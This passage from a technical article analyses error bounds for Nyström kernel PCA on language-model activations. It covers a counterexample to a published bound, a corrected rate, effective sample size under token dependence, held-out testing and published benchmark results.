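With population eigenvalues 6/(π²i²) and a Gaussian kernel, the second factor is 0.6. The typical distance for 1,000 landmarks from a million activations is therefore about 0.024. D is supposed to exceed this distance 90% of the time, but it is a seventh as large.

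Step 1 gives another reason to doubt the result. Its inequality also holds for Subset PCA, which computes its components from the landmarks alone. If n grows while the landmarks stay fixed, these components do not change, yet the stated bound on their excess error falls towards zero.

This objection comes from checking the proof against Pinelis's conditions, not from a published critique. The third version of Hallgren's paper, from August 2022, still contains the step.

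### A counterexample

The proof is faulty, and its conclusion is also false. For a counterexample, suppose each activation's image has length one. Half of its squared length lies along a direction common to all activations, with a sign set by a fair coin. The other half lies along a direction unique to that activation and orthogonal to all the others. The kernel matrix then has 1 on the diagonal, and each off-diagonal entry is ½ if the two activations' signs agree and −½ if they differ.

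The first component of exact kernel PCA is almost exactly the common direction, and it captures ½ + 1/(2n) of the average squared length. The Nyström method can use only combinations of landmark images. The best combination matches the signs of the m images and adds them, which strengthens the common direction but also brings in m private ones. It captures m/(2(m + 1)) of the squared length of an activation outside the landmarks. As n grows, the gap between the two methods approaches 1/(2(m + 1)), or about 0.0005 for 1,000 landmarks.

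The landmarks' first two eigenvalues differ by ½, so the theorem should work well here. The table shows the theorem's bound for one component at 90% confidence. The last column uses the correction described below.

| Activations n | Landmarks m | True gap | Stated bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.0093 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.00049 | 0.00097 | 0.12 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.000097 | 0.12 |
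| 10 million | 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.0000096 | 0.12 |

The true gap is five times the stated bound at a million activations and about 50 times the bound at ten million. The gap is the same for every choice of landmarks and every pattern of signs, so the bound fails on every draw.

More generally, if m is fixed and the landmark eigenvalues are distinct, the stated bound tends to zero as n grows. But the true gap tends to zero only if the landmark span contains the leading population components, which almost never happens with a finite set of landmarks and a Gaussian kernel.

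### The corrected order

The proof can be repaired for i.i.d. activations by comparing every activation with the fixed operator C. The difference C_n − C_m is a weighted sum of the terms φ(x_i)φ(x_i)ᵀ − C, which are independent and average to zero. Each non-landmark has weight 1/n, and each landmark has weight −(1/m − 1/n). The squares of these weights sum to 1/m − 1/n. A lemma of Hallgren's shows that each term has norm at most √2κ, and Pinelis's inequality then gives

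D_corrected = 2κ √(log(2/δ) · (1/m − 1/n))

This is √(n/m) times the stated D. It is still zero when m = n, but for large n it shrinks like 1/√m instead of 1/√n. The bound on the gap for well-separated components is therefore of order 1/m, not 1/n. The counterexample has a gap of about 1/(2m), so this order can't be improved in general.

In the example with eigenvalues 6/(π²i²), D rises from 0.0035 to 0.109. A component now needs an eigenvalue gap of 0.22 for its bound to be informative, and only the first component has a gap that large. The corrected bounds below also include the missing √r.

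| Components r | Error of exact kernel PCA | Stated bound on the gap | Corrected bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.00014 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.0012 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.0051 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.039 | 0.67 |

The corrected bound is valid but of little use, because it would be informative for all five components again only with about 465,000 landmarks out of the million activations.

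Most of this looseness comes from dividing by eigenvalue gaps, which is avoidable for a user who has already run the full Nyström computation and knows the captured variances λ̃_j. Suppose the user draws the landmarks uniformly with replacement. The sum of the r largest eigenvalues is a convex function of a matrix, so on average ν_1 + … + ν_r is at least the variance that exact kernel PCA captures. Replacing one landmark changes this sum by at most κ/m. McDiarmid's inequality, which Hallgren notes that others had applied to kernel PCA by 2002, then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

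gap ≤ (ν_1 + … + ν_r) − (λ̃_1 + … + λ̃_r) + κ √(log(1/δ) / (2m))

For 1,000 landmarks and 90% confidence, the last term is 0.034 for any number of components. Like the earlier theorems about a fixed dataset, this bound doesn't need i.i.d. activations. But computing the λ̃_j requires a pass over all the data, which the original bound was meant to avoid.

### Which landmarks the bound allows

Even the corrected theorem requires C_m to equal C_n on average, and a subsampling rule that favours some kinds of activation breaks this condition. This contradicts Hallgren's claim that the theorem holds for any subsampling distribution, including one that depends on the data.

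Suppose a million activations form two tight clusters of 900,000 and 100,000, with similarity 0 between them, and a rule picks landmarks only from the smaller one. The landmarks have one eigenvalue close to 1 and the rest close to 0, so the stated bound for one component is about 0.00005. Exact kernel PCA captures 0.9 of the average squared length and the Nyström component captures 0.1, so the true gap is 0.8.

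Leverage-score sampling introduces a milder version of this bias by design. With a small threshold, it picks about the same number of landmarks from each cluster, so the landmark eigenvalues are both near 0.5 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. Weighting each landmark by the inverse of its selection probability would remove the bias, but Hallgren's formula uses the unweighted K_mm.

Hallgren also suggests taking the first m points instead of a random sample, so that a program has to read only m records from disk. He notes that in a database query this means adding a limit on the number of rows. It works if the data are i.i.d. draws, since the first m points then have the same distribution as a uniform sample. In an activation file, the first m points might come from only a few contexts, and the eigenvalues of K_mm would then reflect only those contexts.

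The i.i.d. assumption is unnecessary if the points are sampled uniformly at random from the whole file. *Probability Inequalities for Kernel Embeddings in Sampling without Replacement* (Schneider, 2016) compares the average feature-space image of a fixed dataset with that of a random subset. C_n and C_m are such averages for the squared kernel k(x, y)², because the inner product of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ and φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ is k(x, y)². Inequalities like Schneider's can therefore replace step 5 for a fixed activation set, but the dependence on 1/√m remains.

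### The published evaluation

Hallgren tested the bound on four datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository: simulated telescope readings, protein locations in yeast, fetal heart measurements and image segments. He cut each to 1,000 points and drew 50 landmarks uniformly. He used a Gaussian kernel, a Cauchy kernel and a normalised quadratic kernel, with 1 to 10 components and 90% confidence, and plotted averages over 100 draws of the landmarks. (His comparison of Nyström kernel PCA with other methods is a separate experiment.)

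The bound was well above the true gap, and Hallgren calls it fairly conservative. It rose quickly over the first few components and then levelled out. He expected the bound to be much smaller in real applications, where datasets can have millions of points, but that expectation relies on the incorrect rate. Adding points without adding landmarks barely changes the corrected bound.

The test was unlikely to reveal the error, because n was only 20 times m. The stated D is then too small by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, compared with 32 for a million activations and 1,000 landmarks. D is also so large at this size that the error hardly matters. A component needs an eigenvalue gap above 0.21 to be informative, and at most two components can have one because the eigenvalues sum to 1. The bound counts all the others as completely lost by adding their full eigenvalues, so it will hold even if its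 estimate of D is wrong.

Averaging over the 100 draws also hides how often the bound fails, which is what a 90% confidence level is meant to limit. Even the counterexample's stated bound would have looked conservative in this test, because with 1,000 activations and 50 landmarks it is 12 times the true gap.

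## How activation datasets break the independence assumption

Whether activations from one network are independent depends on how the researcher chose the inputs. With the weights fixed, the network is a function that turns a token and its context into a vector. If the researcher draws contexts independently from one distribution and picks one token at random from each, every activation is the same function applied to a separate draw, so the activations are i.i.d. They may still resemble each other closely, because the weights give them a shared mean and shared directions, but these features of the distribution do not make the activations dependent.

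This scheme gives every context equal weight. To represent the average token instead, the researcher would have to draw contexts with probability proportional to their length.

Contexts drawn at random from the model's training corpus can be i.i.d. samples of that corpus, even though the model's weights depend on it. A guarantee based on these samples covers the corpus but may not extend to text the model has never seen.

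### How dependence enters

Real activation sets depart from this scheme in four main ways:

- Many tokens come from each context. They share a topic, a language and an author, and the network computes each activation partly from the tokens before it.
- Text repeats. Repetition alone is harmless: if 2% of all documents contain the same licence notice, independent draws will repeat it too. The problem arises when copies enter together, as when a crawler saves 1,000 versions of one page or a researcher fills one template with 1,000 names. The page or the template is then the independent unit.
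- Researchers write or pick prompts by hand. No distribution generated them, so a population error isn't even defined until someone specifies which other prompts the result should cover.
- Researchers choose new contexts in response to earlier results, for example by adding prompts that the current subspace reconstructs badly. The later contexts then depend on the earlier ones, and hard cases are overrepresented.

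Choosing token positions at random does not remove the first problem. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, cut each of the 10,000 documents in Pile-10k to 1,024 tokens and recorded one million activations per layer at random positions. These activations are effectively an i.i.d. sample from the tokens in those documents, but they are 10,000 groups of about 100 related activations when used as a sample of what the model computes on new documents.

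### Measured dependence in language models

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) projected each activation from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B onto the span of the activations before it in the same context. With 500 preceding tokens, the projection captured up to 80% of the variance.

That figure reflects dependence only to the extent that it exceeds the variance 500 activations from unrelated contexts would capture, so it is not a correlation of 0.8. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, even 500 random directions would capture 12% of the variance of a vector with no preferred direction. Activations have strongly preferred directions, so 500 activations from unrelated contexts would capture much more than that.

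Lubana and colleagues also found that the distribution of activations changes with position in the context. They scaled each activation at position t to unit length, formed the second-moment matrix C_t and estimated the effective rank 1/tr(C_t²), which equals q if the activations spread evenly over q directions. The effective rank rose steadily with position, but not when they shuffled the tokens within each context. The similarity between an activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier also varied with position.

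An activation at position 900 has a different distribution from one at position 10. This violates stationarity, the assumption that a sequence has the same statistics at every point. Most theorems about dependent data rely on that assumption. The difference doesn't matter if the researcher picks one random position per context, because every draw then comes from the same mixture of positions.

The strength of the dependence may differ between layers, so a measurement at one layer is a poor guide to another. Lubana and colleagues trained a model that splits each activation into a part predictable from the context and a new part. The predictable part dominated halfway through Llama but not at layer 26, about 81% of the way through.

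They argue that sparse autoencoders suit such data poorly because their training objective treats the tokens as independent. Kernel PCA also ignores order, so shuffling the activation file leaves its components unchanged. But a method can ignore order without assuming independence, and independence matters only for claims about new activations.

### Effective sample size

Suppose n activations come from independent contexts of L tokens each, and we average some number Y over all of them. Let s² be the variance of Y and ρ the average correlation between two different tokens in the same context. The sum over one context has variance

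Ls² + L(L − 1)ρs²

There are n/L contexts, so the average over all n activations has variance

(s²/n) · (1 + (L − 1)ρ)

With independent activations, the variance would be s²/n. The set is therefore as informative about Y as this many independent activations:

n_eff = n / (1 + (L − 1)ρ)

Ten million activations from 10,000 contexts of 1,000 tokens, with ρ = 0.1, give n_eff = 10⁷/100.9, or about 99,000. n_eff cannot exceed the number of contexts divided by ρ, which is 100,000 here, however long the contexts are, so most of the tokens add almost nothing to it.

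| Random tokens kept per context | Activations | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 53,000 |
| 100 | 1 million | 92,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 99,000 |

Keeping 100 tokens per context preserves 93% of the effective sample size with a tenth of the computation. Using the same computation on more contexts helps much more. Ten million activations from a million contexts, ten from each, would have an effective sample size of 5.3 million.

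The formula depends only on the average correlation, but whether longer contexts help depends on how correlation changes with distance. If correlation falls by 1% with each token of distance, a context of 100,000 tokens is equivalent to about 500 independent activations. If it is 0.1 at every distance, as it might be when the whole context shares a topic, the same context is equivalent to 10.

### Defining ρ for the covariance operator

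Kernel PCA does not average the activations themselves. It averages the operators φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ to get C_n, the sample version of the second-moment operator C, so ρ has to describe the correlation between these operators. Their inner product is k(x, y)², which makes ρ easy to estimate. Let a be the average of k(x, y)² over pairs of different tokens in the same context, and b the average over pairs from different contexts. Then

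ρ = (a − b) / (E k(X, X)² − b)

For a Gaussian kernel, the denominator is 1 − b. If a = 0.19 and b = 0.10, then ρ = 0.1. When all contexts have the same length, the expected squared Hilbert–Schmidt distance between C_n and C is exactly

E ‖C_n − C‖² = (E k(X, X)² − b) / n_eff

The formula holds even if the distribution changes with position, because ρ averages over all pairs of positions.

The correlation between raw activations can be very different from ρ. One example is a linear kernel with activations that all lie along one direction. If each token has a random sign but the size is constant within a context, the raw activations are uncorrelated, while the operators within a context are identical and ρ = 1. If the size never changes and the sign is constant within each context, the raw activations are perfectly correlated, but every operator is the same and C_n has no error. With a Gaussian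 kernel, ρ approaches the raw correlation only when the bandwidth is very wide, and ρ approaches zero when the bandwidth is very narrow.

ρ can also be negative. A start marker that appears exactly once in every 1,000-token context supplies exactly 1/1,000 of C_n, with no sampling error. One random token from each of 10,000 contexts would include about 10 markers, give or take 3. This matters for linear and polynomial kernels because such markers often have massive activations, so a small error in their share can outweigh everything else. Liu and Han's experience shows how disruptive large activations can be. Their method, independent component analysis, met its strict convergence test on only 2 of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small with raw activations, but on 8 after they scaled each activation to length one.

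The correlation also differs between directions, which a single ρ doesn't capture. Along a direction w, the relevant correlation is that of ⟨φ(x), w⟩² between tokens of the same context. It may be close to 1 if w represents the language or subject of the text. With a correlation of 0.8, the ten million activations are equivalent to only about 12,500 independent ones. If just 10 of the 10,000 contexts involve the feature, the estimate of its variance is effectively based on about 10 observations, even though those contexts contain 10,000 tokens.

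### Which guarantees survive

The theorems about a fixed activation set and the exact formulas for the empirical error hold unchanged.

The population theorem of Sterge and colleagues does not apply as stated, because it assumes independent activations. But its proof needs independence only to show that C_n is close to C in every direction. A concentration inequality for dependent activations, meaning a bound on how far their average differs from its expected value, would therefore repair the proof. Replacing n with n_eff in the theorem is not enough, because n_eff describes the average squared error, while the theorem needs a bound that holds in all directions at once with high probability.

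### Contexts as the independent units

The simplest fix is to average within each context first. Let B_g be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the tokens of context g. If the G contexts are i.i.d. and equally long, the B_g are i.i.d. with mean C, however strongly the tokens within a context depend on each other. Each B_g is also no larger than the largest term in its average. The inequality behind the first step of the proof requires independent positive operators of bounded size, so it applies to the B_g even though each combines many activations.

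The sharper form of the bound, N_C(t)(3λ_{r+1} + 12t), therefore still holds for landmarks drawn uniformly from the whole set, but with G in place of n in the condition on t:

t ≥ (9κ/G) log(G/δ)

N_C(t) is again the effective dimension at threshold t, and the bound fails with probability at most 2δ. The next table applies the bound to ten million activations, with a Gaussian kernel, 100 components, 90% confidence and the earlier example eigenvalues, λ_i = 6/(π²i²).

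| Contexts | Tokens per context | Smallest t | Landmarks required | Bound on R(V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 4,000 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.0013 | 42,000 | 0.53 |
| 1 million | 10 | 0.00015 | 440,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 million | 1 | 0.000017 | 4.5 million | 0.11 |

The bound for 10,000 contexts is above 1 and therefore uninformative, although the set contains ten million activations.

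This approach is pessimistic, since it allows for the possibility that all the tokens in a context are copies of each other. An inequality that uses the variance can do better. Bernstein's inequality for averages in a Hilbert space, applied to the B_g, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

‖C_n − C‖ ≤ √(2v log(2/δ) / n_eff) + 2√2 κ log(2/δ) / G

where v = E k(X, X)² − b. The effective sample size governs the first term and the number of contexts governs the second. With v = 0.6, as in the example, 10,000 contexts of 1,000 tokens, ρ = 0.1 and 90% confidence, the bound is 0.0069. Treating all ten million activations as independent would give 0.0006, which is too small by a factor of about 11.

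*Kernel Autocovariance Operators of Stationary Processes* (Mollenhauer, Klus and colleagues, 2020) bounds the effect of such an error on exact kernel PCA. Every eigenvalue changes by at most ‖C_n − C‖, and the projection onto each component changes by at most 4‖C_n − C‖ divided by the gap between that component's eigenvalue and the nearest other eigenvalue. In the example, this gives an informative bound for the first three components, whereas wrongly assuming independence would have seemed to give one for the first seven.

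### Mixing conditions

Another approach is to treat the activations as one long sequence and assume that their dependence on the past fades over time. Statisticians call this mixing, and its versions differ in how they measure dependence. Blanchard and Zadorozhnyi (2017), in *Concentration of weakly dependent Banach-valued sums and applications to statistical learning methods*, use τ-mixing for their results on kernels. The coefficient τ(j) is the most that knowing the whole past can change the expected value of a function of the activation j steps ahead, considering only functions that change no faster than their input. The sequence is τ-mixing if τ(j) falls to zero as j grows.

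Their proof splits the sequence into groups of evenly spaced points, far enough apart to be nearly independent. The group size then replaces the sample size. Wider spacing reduces the dependence within a group but leaves fewer points in it, and the best compromise gives their version of the effective sample size.

For a kernel bounded by 1 with bounded mixed second derivatives, such as a Gaussian, the distance ‖C_n − C‖ between the empirical and true covariance operators is provably at most 42 log(2/η)/√ℓ with probability at least 1 − η, where ℓ is the effective sample size. If the dependence coefficient τ(j) falls exponentially with the lag j at rate θ, then ℓ is about nθ / (2 log(nθ)), setting the other constants to 1. For ten million activations whose dependence decays over about 100 tokens (θ = 0.01), ℓ is about 4,300, while the variance formula for correlations that decay at this rate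 gives an effective sample size of 50,000. With ℓ at 4,300, the bound at 90% confidence is 1.9, which is useless because the distance can never exceed √2. Bringing the bound below 1 would take about 41 million activations.

Mixing is also doubtful within a context, because attention lets a token draw on any earlier token and a subject can persist from the first sentence to the last. If a document stays on tax law, more tokens from it won't show how the model represents chemistry. The average over that document converges to a different value from the average over all documents.

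When independent contexts are joined end to end, activations at least one context length apart are independent, so τ(j) is zero once j reaches the context length. The effective sample size is then at least the number of contexts, so mixing theory gives much the same result as treating each context as one sample, but with worse constants. For the 10,000 contexts in the example, Blanchard and Zadorozhnyi's general inequality gives a bound of 0.31, about 45 times the 0.0069 from Bernstein's inequality. Their kernel results also assume stationarity, which fails here because the distribution of activations changes with position.

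*On the Consistency of Kernel Methods with Dependent Observations* (2024) replaces mixing with a weaker condition, roughly that the observed distribution stabilizes as data accumulate. It proves that support vector machines, a kernel method for prediction, converge to the right answer under this condition. But the convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so the result gives no error bound for a particular n.

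### PCA and Nyström methods on dependent data

No published theorem appears to bound the reconstruction error of Nyström kernel PCA on dependent data, though several results come close. Sterge and Sriperumbudur assume an i.i.d. sample, and so do Sterge and colleagues.

Mollenhauer and colleagues prove that exact kernel PCA recovers the correct eigenvalues and components from a stationary sequence whose long-run averages converge to the population averages. If the dependence between terms decays exponentially with the distance between them, the error in C_n falls at a rate of 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, under a further condition that a Gaussian kernel can satisfy. They do not use landmarks, and they leave the full reconstruction error to other work.

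In *Streaming PCA for Markovian Data*, Kumar and Sarkar (2023) studied Oja's algorithm, a linear PCA method that updates its estimate of the top component after each data point. The usual advice for dependent data is to keep only widely spaced points, but they proved that using every point is better by a factor logarithmic in n. Since Nyström kernel PCA is linear PCA on the vectors ψ(x), a similar result could hold for it if the researcher fixed the landmarks in advance. However, their theorem covers only the top component and requires the data to come from a reversible Markov chain. Activations from text don't meet this requirement, because the next activation depends on more than the current one and the sequence has different statistics in reverse.

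Sun, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Nyström Regularization for Time Series Forecasting*, analyze landmarks on τ-mixing data, but for kernel ridge regression, which predicts an output instead of reconstructing the input. They prove nearly the same error rate as for independent data. They use a block of consecutive points as landmarks so that the landmarks are also τ-mixing. In an activation file with contexts of 1,000 tokens and ρ = 0.1, a block of 4,096 landmarks would be equivalent to only about 41 independent ones. Sampling landmarks uniformly avoids this loss and needs no mixing assumption.

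In a small simulation, Sun and colleagues also found that the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix were smaller for a time series than for independent data, which suggests that a few landmarks can represent dependent data well. Dependence can thus lower the empirical error while making it a less reliable estimate of the error on new contexts.

The closest result is from Meanti, Chatalic and colleagues (2023), who forecast how systems such as a folding protein will move in *Estimating Koopman operators with sketching to provably learn large scale dynamical systems*. One of their estimators first projects the current state onto its leading Nyström kernel PCA components. Their theorems assume i.i.d. pairs of current and next states, an assumption they call unrealistic for data from trajectories. In a short remark, they sketch an extension to mixing data that replaces the sample size n with about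 n/(2j), where j is the spacing at which points are nearly independent. With j = 1,000, ten million activations would count as about 5,000 samples. Even if fully worked out, the extension would bound the forecasting error, not the reconstruction error.

### Distribution shift

Sampling more contexts reduces the harm from dependence, but it doesn't help if the subspace is later applied to prompts from a different distribution. Suppose a subspace V reconstructs every activation from distribution P perfectly, while activations from distribution Q have feature-space images almost orthogonal to V. With a Gaussian kernel, the population error is 0 under P and close to 1 under Q, and data from P can't reveal the error under Q, however much is collected.

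A bound for P extends to Q only with an assumption about how the two are related. If no kind of activation is more than B times as common under Q as under P, then

R_Q(V) ≤ B · R_P(V)

With a Gaussian kernel and no centring, each activation's error lies between 0 and 1, so if 1% of activations come from a new source of prompts, the average error rises by at most 0.01. But the error on those activations could still be 1, and they may be the ones a monitor is meant to catch.

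Theorems that allow the distribution to change over time also require a measure of the change. *Learning Ergodic Dynamical Systems from a Finite Trajectory* (2026) describes a forecasting result by Kuznetsov and Mohri that assumes neither stationarity nor mixing but depends on the discrepancy between the source and target distributions. Estimating that discrepancy requires data from the target.

A change in context length can shift the distribution of activations even when the documents are of the same kind. A researcher who cuts documents to 1,024 tokens, as Liu and Han did, has no activations from position 50,000. Lubana and colleagues found that the effective rank grows with position, so a subspace fitted to short contexts may well miss more of the variance in long ones. Fine-tuning the model also changes the distribution, even if the prompts stay the same.

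Researchers who choose contexts adaptively can sometimes undo the shift. If a program selects each context with a known, nonzero probability, weighting that context's activations by the inverse of the probability restores the original average. This correction doesn't work for hand-picked prompts because they have no known selection probabilities.

### Testing on held-out contexts

A held-out test avoids most of these difficulties if the researcher holds out whole contexts. Holding out random tokens does not work, because other tokens from the same contexts remain in the training set. In an extreme case, activations have similarity 1 within a context and 0 across contexts. With a landmark and a component for each training context, held-out tokens from those contexts would have an error of 0, while every token from a new context would have an error of 1.

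The test has four steps:

1. Group contexts that share a source document, a template or near-duplicate text, and assign each group to either the training set or the test set. If some groups contain several contexts, use groups in place of contexts in the steps below.
2. Choose the landmarks, bandwidth, mean and components using only the training set.
3. For each test context g, compute e_g, the average squared distance from its activations to the subspace. Without centring, the squared distance for an activation x is k(x, x) minus the sum of its squared scores.
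4. Report the mean of the e_g and its standard error, which is their standard deviation divided by √H, where H is the number of test contexts.

For centred components, the squared distance is k(x, x) − 2ψ̄·ψ(x) + ‖ψ̄‖² minus the sum of the squared centred scores, where ψ̄ is the training mean. If the contexts differ in length and the goal is the average error per token, each e_g needs a weight proportional to the length of its context. Resampling whole contexts with replacement then gives the standard error.

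Suppose a test set has 1,000 contexts of 1,000 tokens each. The mean error is 0.20, and the standard deviation of the context means is 0.08, so the standard error is 0.0025. If the standard deviation between individual tokens is 0.2, treating the million tokens as independent would give a standard error of 0.0002, about 13 times too small.

The test also provides a guarantee. Without centring, a Gaussian kernel keeps every e_g between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

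R(V) ≤ mean of the e_g + √(log(1/δ) / (2H))

At 95% confidence, the last term is 0.039 and the population error is at most 0.239. The bound allows any dependence between tokens within a context, and its formula doesn't include the eigenvalues or the number of landmarks. In its example, the repaired theorem required a million contexts to guarantee an error of 0.20, whereas this bound is within 0.04 of the measured error with 1,000 contexts. But it applies only to the subspace being tested and can't predict how many landmarks or components a user will need.

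Using the test contexts to choose between settings loosens the bound. For 50 combinations of bandwidth and number of components, δ becomes δ/50 and the last term rises to 0.059. Setting aside a third group of contexts for the final test avoids this increase.

The errors of individual contexts are also worth examining, because a mean of 0.20 could come from 800 contexts that the subspace reconstructs perfectly and 200 that it misses completely. Plotting error against token position would show whether reconstruction gets worse at later positions in a context.

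## Measured accuracy and running time

Most published tests of Nyström kernel PCA use no more than a few thousand points, because exact kernel PCA has to run on the same data for comparison. The largest test on neural features, by Fang and colleagues, covers 1.28 million vectors, but it measures how well the method detects unfamiliar images, not how closely the method matches exact kernel PCA.

### MNIST digits

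Sterge and colleagues ran both methods on MNIST images of the handwritten digits 5 (5,421 images) and 2 (5,958 images), each with 784 pixels. They drew 100, 500 or 1,000 landmarks uniformly, repeated each run 100 times and varied the number of components from 1 to the number of landmarks. With few components, the two methods had similar empirical errors.

Exact kernel PCA took 337 seconds on one digit and 478 seconds on the other, and the Nyström version was much faster. Both figure captions name digit 5, but the text assigns the figure with the longer time to digit 2. The times support the text, because digit 2 has 10% more images, which should increase a cubic running time by about 33%, and the longer run took 42% more time. If each eigendecomposition takes 9n³ operations, both runs performed only about 4 billion operations a second. A current laptop could finish either run in under a minute,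 so these times are a poor guide to current running times.

No subspace of the same dimension has a smaller empirical error than exact kernel PCA, so the Nyström error that Sterge and colleagues measured cannot be lower than the exact error. Beyond a certain number of components, it nevertheless appeared to be lower, which they call surprising.

Rounding error is a likely cause of the Nyström error curve falling below the exact one. Multiplying by K_mm^{-1/2} amplifies rounding error, and a little spurious variance is enough to produce this effect once the exact error is close to zero. Checking that ‖ψ(x)‖² never exceeds k(x, x) can catch some of these errors.

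The paper does not report the scale of the pixel values, which determines how non-linear the test was. The kernel was exp(−10⁻⁷‖x − y‖²). With raw pixel values from 0 to 255, the similarity between two images could in principle fall as low as 0.006. If the pixels had been rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, every pair of images would have had a similarity above 0.9999, and kernel PCA would have been almost the same as linear PCA.

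The experiment also measured error only on the images used to fit the components, so it did not test the same paper's theorem, which bounds the error on new images.

### Eight small datasets

Hallgren cut eight datasets to 1,000 points each, fitted each method on a random half of the points and measured the share of variance it captured on the other half. He used a Gaussian kernel and 100 uniformly drawn landmarks. On six of the datasets, he set the bandwidth to the median distance between landmarks. The table shows results for three datasets: simulated telescope readings, small images of handwritten digits, and word counts from blog articles.

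| Dataset | Components | Subset PCA | Nyström | Exact kernel PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope | 10 | 0.661 | 0.704 | 0.712 |
| Digits | 1 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.072 |
| Digits | 10 | 0.395 | 0.426 | 0.450 |
| Blog articles | 10 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0160 |

The Nyström version captured 99% as much variance as exact kernel PCA on the telescope data, but only 78% as much on the blog articles. Hallgren concludes that it came very close to the exact method on every dataset, which is fair for the telescope data. On the blog articles, the reconstruction errors were nearly equal, at 98.75% of the variance for Nyström and 98.40% for exact kernel PCA, because both methods missed almost all of the variance. A small gap in error therefore indicates a good approximation only if the exact error is itself small.

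With one component on the digits, Subset PCA did better than both other methods. Hallgren's proof rules this out only for the points used for fitting, so it can happen on held-out data.

The results come from a single random split and can be erratic. On the digits, linear PCA captured 18% of the held-out variance with eight components and 37% with nine. On the data used for fitting, each component captures no more variance than the one before. On the held-out data, the ninth captured more than the first eight together, so the two halves must have differed greatly along the ninth component.

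On 500 points, Nyström kernel PCA took 0.99 seconds on average and exact kernel PCA took 2.75 seconds, a speedup of 2.8. This is well below the speedup of about 50 suggested by counting only matrix products and eigendecompositions, because at this size the program spent much of its time on other work. That work included building the kernel matrices in Python, for which the exact method needs only five times as many kernel evaluations. The test is too small to measure the savings on millions of points.

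Hallgren also used the Nyström scores to predict an outcome in a data set of 1,503 measurements from NASA wind-tunnel tests. A linear regression on 90 components from 100 landmarks explained 74% of the variance in the test set, compared with 72% for Nyström kernel ridge regression. He tuned the settings by hand and reported these figures for one random split, so the difference is too small to favour either method.

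### Landmark selection on 20 datasets

Randomly pivoted Cholesky had the lowest error on all 20 datasets in a comparison that measured the error of the landmark span before any components were discarded. Chen and colleagues standardised the features and used a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth equal to the square root of the number of features.

The table gives the relative trace error, tr(K − K̃) / tr(K), for 1,000 landmarks on four of the datasets. The greedy method always picks the point farthest from the span of the landmarks already chosen. The last column gives the error of the best 1,000-dimensional subspace.

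| Dataset | Uniform | Leverage scores | Greedy | Randomly pivoted Cholesky | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YearPredictionMSD | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.173 | 0.116 | 0.068 |
| creditcard | 0.048 | 0.037 | 0.058 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| covtype_binary | 0.0091 | 0.0021 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 |
| COMET_MC_SAMPLE | 0.0037 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |

On the 11 datasets where the best possible error was above 0.4%, uniform sampling had 2% to 60% more error than randomly pivoted Cholesky. On the other nine, it had between 1.8 times and 85 million times as much. The greedy method had more error than uniform sampling on all of the first 11 datasets and less on all of the other nine.

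Careful landmark selection helps much less when a user keeps only a few components. On COMET_MC_SAMPLE, uniform landmarks miss 0.37% of the kernel matrix's trace, so the trace bound limits the final subspace's error to at most 0.0037 above that of exact kernel PCA. If 100 components leave an error of 0.2, better landmarks would make no visible difference to the average error.

The way landmarks are chosen can still matter for rare points. Chen and colleagues drew a smiling face with 10,000 points in the plane, of which 100 formed the eyes, and picked 40 landmarks. Uniform sampling usually missed the eyes, while randomly pivoted Cholesky found them. They report a 99.6% chance that uniform sampling misses both eyes, which doesn't match these counts. Forty uniform draws would miss all 100 eye points about 67% of the time, and would miss at least one of two equal eyes about 97% of the time.

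A test on real molecules had a similar result. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 landmarks and 100,000 molecules to fit a kernel ridge regression that predicts an electronic energy. The fit took five minutes on a laptop, whereas storing the full kernel matrix would have required 40 GB. Uniform sampling was slightly more accurate than the other selection methods when averaged over about 33,000 test molecules. But on the nine largest molecules, uniform sampling had an average error of 51%, compared with 3% for randomly pivoted Cholesky.

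Uniform sampling needs mn kernel evaluations, and randomly pivoted Cholesky needs barely more. In the two-dimensional examples, leverage-score sampling took about 3mn evaluations. Determinantal point process sampling has slightly stronger guarantees, but it took between 80mn and 200mn.

### Nyström clustering

Nyström approximations also speed up spectral clustering, a close relative of kernel PCA. Spectral clustering divides each entry of the kernel matrix K by the square roots of its row sum and column sum, finds the leading eigenvectors of the result, and groups points with similar coordinates along them. One common form is called normalized cuts. With landmarks, a program replaces K with the approximation K̃ and doesn't have to form either matrix in full.

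Chen and colleagues clustered 250,000 snapshots of a simulated molecule, each described by 30 coordinates, into four groups. With 150 landmarks, the clustering took 20 seconds on a laptop. Uniform, leverage-score and greedy selection misassigned 9 to 14 times as many snapshots as randomly pivoted Cholesky. The reference labels came from the same method with 1,000 landmarks, so the test measured agreement with a finer approximation. Chen and colleagues note that these labels were consistent with previously published clusters.

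*AlignedCut* (Yang, Gee and Shi, 2024) and the related software library ncut-pytorch apply Nyström normalized cuts to features from neural networks. Good clusters are weaker evidence of an accurate approximation than a low reconstruction error is. The molecular clustering used only three eigenvectors, and an approximation can get those right while losing most of the finer structure.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

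Fang and colleagues fitted a subspace to a classifier's features for the ImageNet training images, in order to flag unfamiliar images by their reconstruction error. They took the features from just before the final layer. Their main network was ResNet-50, an image classifier with 2,048 features at that point.

Their kernel first scales each feature vector to length one and then applies a Gaussian kernel:

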